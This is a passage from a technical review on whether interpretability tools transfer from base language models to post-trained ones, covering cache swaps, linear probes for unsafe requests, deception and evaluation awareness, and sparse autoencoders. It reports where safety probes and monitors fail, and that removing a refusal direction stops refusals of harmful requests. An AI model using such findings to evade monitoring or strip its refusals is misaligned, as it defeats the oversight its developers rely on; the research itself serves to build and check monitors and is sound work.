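Mean ablation can miss a behaviour's dependence on the system prompt. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so chats that start with the same system prompt have the same activations at those positions. If every chat in the reference set starts with that prompt, mean ablation matched by position replaces each of these activations with itself. The output then can't change, even if the behaviour depends entirely on the system prompt. Resampling activations from the same chats has the same flaw.

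Other choices can delete the behaviour under study. Zero ablation at template positions removes whatever fine-tuning added there. A mean taken from web text, or a single mean over all positions, will probably remove much of it too, and using raw prompts removes the positions themselves. Suppose a researcher wants to find which heads produce German words in a model fine-tuned to answer in German. If the ablation covers the template positions, the model may switch to English, and a head that only helped trigger German will look necessary for producing German words.

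Researchers can avoid this by ablating heads during the reply but not at the template positions, and testing those positions separately. Reports of either test should state which positions the ablation covered and which template and system prompt the reference inputs had.

### What a mixture of two models can show

A model that uses another model's cache processes a combination of states that neither model produces alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched activations often fall outside a network's natural distribution, across a wide range of methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. A swap can therefore change the output through a process that doesn't occur when either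 model runs normally.

Loos and Eberle checked whether the mixed models still wrote coherent text. A judge model gave average coherence scores of 97 to 99 on the tasks it assessed, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain those results. But in the parsing task, 17% to 41% of replies ended in repetition when the fine-tuned model used the original model's cache for both prompt and reply, so the loss of accuracy in that condition is poor evidence that the capability was stored in the cache. Even when the text is coherent, the model may not have produced it in the usual way.

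The swap that makes an unmodified model start answering in German is stronger evidence than the swap that makes the trained model stop. A mismatch between cache and weights could easily disrupt a trained habit, which could explain the loss of German answers. It is much harder to see how a mismatch alone could make an unmodified model produce them.

The findings also depend on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA at the standard learning rate, German disappeared when the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 used the original model's cache for the prompt. At ten times that rate, German remained in 64% of replies. When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights at a high learning rate, it remained in 97% of replies, and the original model replied in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache. Developers who turn a base model into an assistant usually change far more than one narrow behaviour,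 so these experiments can't show how much of general post-training works through the template positions.

*To cache or not to cache* (2026), which Loos and Eberle cite, is closer to that case. It tested instruction-tuned models with caches from their base models, and most became more harmful. Safe behaviour may depend partly on how a post-trained model processes the prompt, or the foreign cache may have disrupted the model. Swapping caches between two models post-trained separately from the same base, with the same data, could help separate these explanations. If both remain safe, a mismatch between cache and weights isn't enough to cause the harm.

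## Using a base model's probe on a post-trained model

A linear probe measures a model's internal states without changing them, unlike activation patching. Developers use probes to monitor requests and replies because a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples to train and almost no computation to run. Reusing an old probe on a new post-trained model saves them from labelling and training again, but the probe may not work on the new model's activations.

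### How a probe produces a score

To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on labelled prompts, records the activation x at one layer and one token position (or an average over several positions), and fits a weight vector w and an offset b. The probe's score for a new input is

score(x) = w · x + b

Logistic regression chooses w and b so that a positive score means the label is more likely than not. The difference-of-means method sets w to the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. With either method, the score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so even large changes to x perpendicular to w don't affect the score.

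Researchers usually standardise the activations before training a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. When they move the probe to another model, they can keep the old means and deviations or compute new ones. Computing new ones can hide a shift in the activations that would distort the probe's output if the old ones were kept.

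The usual measure of a probe is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and below 0.5 if the probe orders the classes the wrong way round. The sensitivity measure d′, from signal detection theory, is the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, then

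d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81, 0.95 to 2.33 and 0.99 to 3.29. Near the top of the scale, a small change in AUC can therefore be a large change in separation.

When a researcher applies a base model's probe to a chat assistant, both the weights and the prompt format change. If the researcher always reads the last token, the reading position changes too. A single before-and-after comparison then can't show which of the three changes caused a drop in AUC.

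### New weights with the same prompts

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, changed the weights and kept the prompts and reading position fixed. The test covered four base models and two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

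For each base model, Tsatsos trained a logistic-regression probe to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in the XSTest dataset from its 250 safe ones. Both classes contain the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" and in an unsafe question about killing a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and applied each probe to both of that model's successors without changing its weights, offset or standardisation.

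The table gives the AUC on types of prompt not in the probe's training data. The safety direction is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones, and the rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

| Base model and successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
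| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
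| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from its value on the base model. Larger rotations didn't reliably lead to larger drops in AUC.

Geometry explains much of this. Picture the two classes as round clouds with the same spread σ, whose centres are a distance D apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other has a d′ of D/σ. If the clouds turn by an angle θ while the probe stays where it was, the distance between the centres along the probe shrinks to D cos θ. The spread is the same in every direction, so it remains σ, and

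d′(transferred probe) = d′(own probe) · cos θ

The distilled Llama model has the largest rotation in the table, at 35° (cos θ = 0.82). Its own probe has an AUC of 0.930, or a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying that d′ by 0.82 gives 1.71, so the predicted AUC is 0.886, a drop of only 0.044. The measured AUC was slightly higher than predicted, at 0.897.

The classes were also easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, which offset part of the loss. The transferred probe had a lower AUC than the successor's own probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Auditors should use this comparison to measure the loss from reusing a probe, because AUC can stay stable between the two models when a gain from the new model offsets a loss from the old probe.

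On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the available d′, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't use, which is possible because a logistic-regression probe needn't point exactly along the safety direction. This explanation remains tentative because, on the instruction-tuned models, the share kept was sometimes above the prediction and sometimes below it.

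The rotation wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A preliminary run also included models trained only by reinforcement learning. Their activations had barely changed, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so these models couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after activations change.

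The main uncertainty comes from the small training set of 450 prompts. For the distilled models, the 95% intervals include losses of up to 0.045, and these intervals are somewhat too narrow because the repeated tests share most of their training data. The agreement across four families is better evidence than any single row.

All of these results, including those for the instruction-tuned models, come from raw prompts, so they don't show that a base model's probe works in a deployed assistant. With Llama's template, at least four of the last eight tokens would come from the template instead of the user's words, so the same averaging rule would combine different activations. Tsatsos also left out the start token. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate output without that token, so even the Llama base model may have received an unusual input.

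### Harmful requests and alarming words

A probe for harmful requests may be detecting only harmful-sounding words. To check this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on short sequences of characters from the text alone. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so on this set the activations provided information that the spelling did not.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was less consistent on another benchmark, OR-Bench. Tsatsos used 655 of its toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, a margin of 0.03 to 0.20. The probes still transferred about as well as before, with changes in AUC between −0.015 and +0.053. A probe can therefore transfer well between models even if it is only moderately good at its task.

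At their default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts as unsafe, but at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The AUC also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Every probe separated the toxic prompts from the ordinary instructions with an AUC of at least 0.944. A developer who used only ordinary instructions as the baseline distribution would greatly overestimate how well the probe handles a novelist's or a nurse's questions.

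### Truthfulness, refusal and evaluation awareness

The property a probe measures may matter as much as the training method. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained difference-of-means probes to tell true statements from false ones. Each prompt contained four worked examples and a final statement, and the probe used the activation at the last token. For each test set, they trained the probe on five other sets of statements. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

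| Statements about | Instruct model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe did better on three sets and worse on three. Du and colleagues also found that the two models' truthfulness directions had a high cosine similarity, and that adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations changed the post-trained model's answers about as effectively as adding its own.

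Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and used it for steering. Removing the direction should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They tested this on the Instruct model with 100 requests of each kind.

| Direction used for steering | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
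|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| From a version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, and the two models' directions had very low cosine similarity. The model with only supervised fine-tuning was an exception. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, although removing that direction didn't stop it from refusing harmful ones. Du and colleagues took each direction from the token position and layer where steering worked best, so the low similarity could partly reflect differences in position and layer.

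This is consistent with Tsatsos's findings, because steering tests whether a direction controls behaviour, while a probe only has to separate two kinds of input. A post-trained model might still represent harmful requests along the old direction but use another one to trigger its refusals.

The correct labels for a behaviour probe can also change with the model. The Llama base model refused 21% of the harmful requests and the Instruct model refused 98%, so many prompts labelled "not refused" for the base model should be labelled "refused" for the Instruct model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar problem when they moved probes between unrelated models. Their logistic-regression probe, which predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, had an AUC of 0.82 when trained on the model it was tested on, but 0.62 when transferred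 from another model. Part of the drop occurred because the models changed their answers on different prompts. A behaviour probe therefore needs new labels from the post-trained model, even if the prompts stay the same.

Research on evaluation awareness, the extent to which a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, gives some evidence about when a direction changes during post-training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts telling the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They computed it separately for the base version of Olmo 3 and for the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training.

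| Olmo 3 model | Cosine between base and later directions | Cosine among the later directions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.72 | At least 0.998 |
| 32B | 0.83 | At least 0.998 |

These cosines correspond to angles of about 44° and 34° between the base model and the later versions, and less than 4° among the later ones. The direction also separated real conversations from benchmark prompts better after supervised fine-tuning, and its performance then stayed about the same.

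Heidari and colleagues used each version's own direction, so they didn't measure how well the base model's direction works on later versions. By the geometric rule above, a direction at a cosine of 0.72 would keep 72% of the d′, lowering an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.73. The results suggest that a developer with access to intermediate versions should train the probe after supervised fine-tuning, since the direction hardly changed afterwards.

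### The text and the place where the answer forms

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared activations from the text a model is judging with activations from the place where its answer forms, in six base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 short German chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. In the main test, both versions of each model received the same raw prompt, which contained an instruction, the text, a question and a cue for the answer.

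Laubrock scored each answer by the difference in log-probability between the words for "AI" and "human", and computed d′ from these scores. Probes at two thirds of the network's depth had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The answers' d′ was often near zero and sometimes negative, which means that the answers favored "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The probes could have succeeded without any special knowledge in the models, because a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on the chats.

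To test whether probes transfer between versions of a model, Laubrock trained a probe on each version and applied it to the other. At the text positions, the average drop in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the drop grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe with a d′ of 2.66, a drop of 1.9 would lower the AUC from 0.97 to about 0.70.

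The result for the text positions is less certain than the averages suggest. On the summaries and newspaper segments, most probes already had the highest d′ possible with that number of texts, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. The chats are the better test, and the largest loss for any model there was 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each model's activations separately, so the test shows whether the direction transfers but not whether the same threshold would still work.

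These findings help explain why Tsatsos's probes transferred so well. The probes used the last eight tokens of a raw prompt, which belong to the request itself because no question or assistant header follows them. Du and colleagues used the last token and still found no overall loss for truthfulness. They chose one layer where the information was strong and gave both models four worked examples of the answer format. Laubrock's losses were largest in the later layers and without such examples, which may explain why the results differ.

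Laubrock used model stitching, which runs the first layers of one version of a model and passes their activations to the remaining layers of another, to find which weights had changed the answers. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of 0.43, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to −0.04. With the first eight of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ was 0.59. With the first eight from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first six layers with fine-tuned ones lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.48, close to the fine-tuned model's −0.50.

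The early layers therefore contain weights that can produce the change, which is evidence that post-training affects more than the last steps before the answer. But some mixed models fell outside the range of the two originals. For example, a single fine-tuned layer below the base model's other layers raised Apertus to 0.73. Stitching layers from two models together can create effects of its own, especially in judgements already close to guessing.

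Activation patching traced most of the difference between the models to the question and answer cue. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus model the base model's activations for the text left d′ near zero, at −0.11. Giving it the base model's activations for the question and answer cue raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's score. The reverse patch lowered the base model's d′ to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

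Laubrock then repeated the patching at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, the text's activations had no clear effect at any of them. In Apertus, they accounted for between about a quarter and two thirds of the difference at several layers up to layer 12, and none from layer 14 onwards. A probe in the first third of the network could therefore be reading a representation of the text that post-training has changed, even though Laubrock's probes transferred well at those positions. From the middle of the network onwards, the changes that affected the answers were at the positions after the text. These prompts had no chat template, so post-training can have this effect at positions other than the template tokens that mattered in Loos and Eberle's cache swaps.

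### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes trained on these statements separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, but several models answered poorly. Supervised fine-tuning raised the answers' d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus. The Gemma 3 models also improved, though their base versions put little probability on the two answer words. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

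Stitching located most of this repair in layers 9 to 16. In all four models that Laubrock patched, the activations after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. At earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed. Patching these alone transferred up to 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Post-training can therefore change both how a model represents the text and how it turns that representation into an answer.

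A probe trained on simple statements can fail on negated ones, which is a reason for caution about reusing it. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, such a probe ranked negated statements the wrong way round, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". When Laubrock trained the same kind of probe on the fine-tuned versions, the d′ was 0.69 and 3.05. The six test sets in the table from Du and colleagues contain no negated statements, so their good transfer results don't rule out this failure.

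Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements on news texts to a training set of 20,000 ordinary conversations. When the OLMo 2 base model was trained on the combined set, its answers had a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments, compared with −0.06 after training on the conversations alone. On the chats, the added judgements lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58. A news-trained probe from the untouched base model also ranked the chats in the wrong direction, at −0.44, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on the combined set.

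Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to use signs of AI authorship that are reliable in news but misleading in chats. The error came from moving to another kind of text. The probes at the text positions hardly changed, so a test of transfer between the two models would have looked successful.

### The wording behind the probe

The choice of prompts can affect a probe's performance more than the choice of layer. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception. They placed each factual statement in the assistant's turn twice, once after a system prompt that called for honesty and once after one that called for deception. The default prompts told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They varied the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens,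 then calculated how much of the variance in AUC each choice explained.

| Choice made in training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The design makes it likely that the system prompt will have a large effect. The facts are the same in both classes, so they mostly cancel out, leaving the difference between the two instructions. The percentages also depend on the range of layers and prompts tested. The Gemma test covered only three layers, while the study's prompts came from 57 pairs, seven of which described behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If those seven were included in the analysis, they would have increased the system prompt's share.

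The choice of training prompt affected how well the probe detected lies. On one test set, in which models come under pressure to contradict facts they know, the default probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the better prompt after seeing the results, so a developer can't count on that gain. When they trained probes on the test sets' own examples, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contained the necessary information and the default probe was using the wrong direction. The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

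Noël (2026) measured how far such directions move in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair of framings had a cosine of 0.9995, even when they came from different tasks. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. This angle is larger than the one Heidari and colleagues found between the Olmo base models and their successors, although the models and methods differ.

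In Noël's test of four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the probe's score, and most of the rest came from how each model responded to each framing. Depending on the framing, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. A comparison of a base model with its successor using one pair of prompts could therefore reflect a quirk of the wording. Noël estimates that a defensible comparison needs about nine framings.

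The examples used to test a probe can cause a similar problem. In Noël's test set, a classifier that only counted words separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a design that separates a prompt's purpose from its form by presenting both evaluation questions and ordinary requests in two ways, as benchmark items and as casual conversation. If the probe's score follows form across all four groups, a high AUC on the usual comparison is weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

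Neither Natarajan and colleagues nor Noël tested one fixed probe with and without a chat template. Their results show that wording inside a format can change a probe's direction, so it is risky to assume that adding the whole template is harmless. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a suitable test. The paper fits a probe to an unmodified model without a chat template, freezes the probe, and applies it to fine-tuned versions of the model with a plain prompt and under three system-prompt conditions. Comparing versions under one prompt measures the effect of the weights, and comparing prompts within one version measures the effect of the format.

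### Checking a transferred probe

A researcher can find out why a probe fails by changing one thing at a time, with the same labelled requests in every test.

| Probe and model | Format and reading position | What a drop from the previous row suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Base probe, base model | Raw prompt, last token of the request | (starting point) |
| Base probe, post-trained model | Raw prompt, last token of the request | The new weights changed the activations |
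| Base probe, post-trained model | Chat template, last token of the request | The template before the request changed them |
| Base probe, post-trained model | Chat template, end of the assistant header | The probe doesn't suit the new position |

If the AUC drops, the researcher should train a new probe in the condition where it dropped. If the new probe works, the model still represents the property but along another direction. If it also fails, the information may be missing from that layer and position, or a linear probe may be unable to extract it. Comparing the old and new directions can't replace this test, because a probe can transfer well even when the two directions differ greatly. When Alpman and Altun moved probes for difficult mathematics problems between models, the transferred and newly trained directions had a cosine of about 0.13, but the transferred probes kept about 95%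 of the AUC above chance.

A probe that passes on AUC still needs a new threshold. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but can push many more requests over a fixed threshold. This probably happened in Tsatsos's experiments, where the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, though no AUC fell by more than 0.015. Thresholds can also fail when only the prompts change. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

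Developers should set the threshold on harmless requests like those the assistant will receive, formatted in the assistant's own chat template. Alpman and Altun used each model's native template and set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset. On safe prompts from another dataset, XSTest, the false alarm rate was 31% with transferred probes and 27% with newly trained ones. When they used some of XSTest's safe prompts to set the threshold, the rate on the rest was close to 5%.

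Any score can meet that target with a suitable threshold, so the share of harmful requests a probe catches at that threshold is a better measure of its usefulness. In Alpman and Altun's test, transferred difference-of-means probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and transferred logistic-regression probes caught 51%, although their AUCs were about 0.97 and 0.9.

Even the better probe could be impractical where harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A probe that catches 81% of them with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 81 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 60 flagged requests would be harmful. The false-positive rate could be much higher than 5% if many harmless requests contain alarming words, as they might in a medical or security service. A developer should therefore measure the rate separately for those requests.

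## Using feature dictionaries on chat inputs

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a dictionary of tens of thousands of features and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Python programming. Because training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, researchers often study a chat assistant using a dictionary trained on its base model's activations on web text.

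### Accuracy and sparsity

For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder first computes the strength zᵢ of every feature, then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a common training loss:

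L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Another common design, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

Training minimises the average of this loss over all training tokens, so a feature for a rare concept reduces it very little. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) suggests this is why web-text dictionaries miss concepts specific to chats. Text about harm is common on the web, but instructions to do something harmful are rare. A dictionary with about 32,000 features may therefore include a feature for harm in general but none for requests that an assistant should refuse.

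### Loss recovered

To test a dictionary, researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure the next-token loss. They compare it with the loss of the unmodified model, L_clean, and with the loss after setting the activations to zero, L_zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on Mistral-7B's base model and another on its chat model, using web text for both. On web text without a template, the chat model's loss was 1.70 normally, 1.80 when the base dictionary's reconstructions replaced its activations, and 10.37 when zeros replaced them. The base dictionary therefore recovered 98.85% of the loss (8.57/8.67), compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary.

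Both figures look high partly because the comparison with zeros is lenient. The zero baseline has a loss of 10.37, the same as guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary. A dictionary that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.57, making the perplexity 2.4 times as high, would still recover 90%. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the zero baseline very unrealistic.

The table also gives results for the chat model on other text. Each cell lists the result for the base dictionary first and the chat model's own dictionary second.

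| Text | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, extreme activations removed | 98.85% / 99.01% | 60.9% / 69.2% | 126 / 101 |
| The chat model's own replies | 97.42% / 97.67% | 49.7% / 54.4% | 190 / 168 |
| Users' instructions | 99.95% / 100.9% | 52.3% / 62.6% | 147 / 95 |
| Web text, all activations | 98.38% / 99.01% | 32.2% / 69.4% | 170 / 101 |

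The base dictionary's disadvantage is clearer in the last two columns. In the first row, it leaves 27% more of the variance unexplained, even though it uses more features. On the chat model's replies, both dictionaries do worse than their loss recovered suggests. The model's loss on its own replies is only 0.16, and either dictionary's reconstructions roughly triple it. Loss recovered can exceed 100% on users' instructions because the reconstructions happened to make those words more predictable. Kissane and colleagues consider that row hard to interpret, since instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict users' instructions.

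The extreme activations make up about 0.2% of the total and occur almost entirely at start tokens and line breaks. When Kissane and colleagues kept them, the base dictionary's average squared error was 724,350, compared with 1,054 for the chat model's own dictionary, but its "loss recovered" score fell by less than half a point. Training the base dictionary on a further 5 million tokens of chat-model activations reduced the error to 1,189. Training the chat model's dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens.

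Transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually much between the base and chat versions. All these tests used a middle layer, so they don't establish that dictionaries transfer at other layers.

### Changes in text and changes in weights

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of chat text and new weights. They trained base dictionaries on web text for six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths, and measured the share of variance their reconstructions left unexplained. Switching the base model from web text to chats increased this share by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%. The text therefore mattered about twice as much as the weights, but the 5% includes differences in topic and style, so it isn't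 an estimate of the template's effect.

Qwen2.5 dictionaries hardly got worse in either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. That fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 base models answer bare questions the way fine-tuned models do.

A dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations well even when the active features differ from those in the base model. Galichin and colleagues gave base and chat models the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of tokens. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, 10% to 50% were active in both. Since their dictionaries used 100 features per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 features. The reconstruction was still closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was.

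Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift and conclude that post-training recombines existing concepts instead of adding new ones. The evidence for drift is fairly good, although some of it follows from selecting tokens where the activations differed. The conclusion about new concepts has weaker support, because a dictionary trained only on a base model has no feature for a concept that first appears in post-training. Such a concept would show up as a combination of old features or as reconstruction error.

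### A gap that the average hides

A dictionary can score well overall and still represent one important concept badly. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this on the refusal direction, again a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. They took Google's dictionaries for five layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model and trained copies further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

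| Measure on the chat model | Base dictionary | Chat-adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, web text | 96% to 99% | 96% to 99% |
| Loss recovered, the model's replies | 98% to 99% | 100% |
| Cosine between original and reconstructed refusal direction | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The difference in cosine, which Yeo and colleagues describe as slight, is larger than it looks. Even after the best rescaling, the base dictionary's reconstruction misses 26% of the direction's squared length (one minus the squared cosine), compared with 4% for the adapted dictionary's. A large difference is also hard to see from the scores on replies. The base dictionaries added 0.13 to 0.18 to the model's loss of 0.30, while the adapted ones added 0.02 to 0.04.

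Averaging over tokens can hide such a gap because the concept may matter at only a few positions. In a hypothetical 200-token chat, a poor reconstruction adds 2 to the loss at one token and has no effect elsewhere. The average loss rises by 0.01, and loss recovered falls by about 0.1 percentage points, using the denominator of 8.67 from the Mistral test. If that token determines whether the model refuses or complies, the error could change the whole reply. Squared error has a similar weakness, since omitting a direction that accounts for little of the variance adds little to the total.

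In their second post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tested whether the training text or the model was responsible. They trained dictionaries on a small Qwen chat model using either web text or LMSYS chats, both wrapped in Qwen's template. On chats, the web-text dictionary recovered 95.07% of the loss and the chat dictionary 96.18%. But templated web text was a poor substitute for real chats in capturing the refusal direction. It took more than 32 web-text features to approximate that direction better than a single chat feature did. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats also reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

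Training dictionaries on chats solves only part of the problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used dictionary features to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. Google had trained its original dictionaries for the chat model on web text formatted as user prompts, without replies. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap between dictionary features and ordinary linear probes on the disguised requests. Linear probes also did worse on the dictionaries' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the dictionaries had discarded relevant information. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

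After adapting a dictionary, researchers should also check that any labels they had given its features still fit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) argues, using a simplified linear model, that adaptation can restore a dictionary's reconstructions without guaranteeing anything about how its features are organised.

### Crosscoders

When separate dictionaries are trained on the base and chat models, a feature found only in the chat model's dictionary may not be a concept that post-training added. Many features would fail to match even if the models were identical. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that large dictionaries for one Llama 3 8B layer shared 30% of their features when only their random starting weights differed.

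A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. It reads the two models' activations on the same token and computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

x̂_base = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(base),  x̂_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

If a feature's base direction has length zero, the feature contributes only to the chat reconstruction and appears to be chat-only. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this can be an artefact of the sparsity penalty in the original design:

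penalty = λ Σⱼ fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

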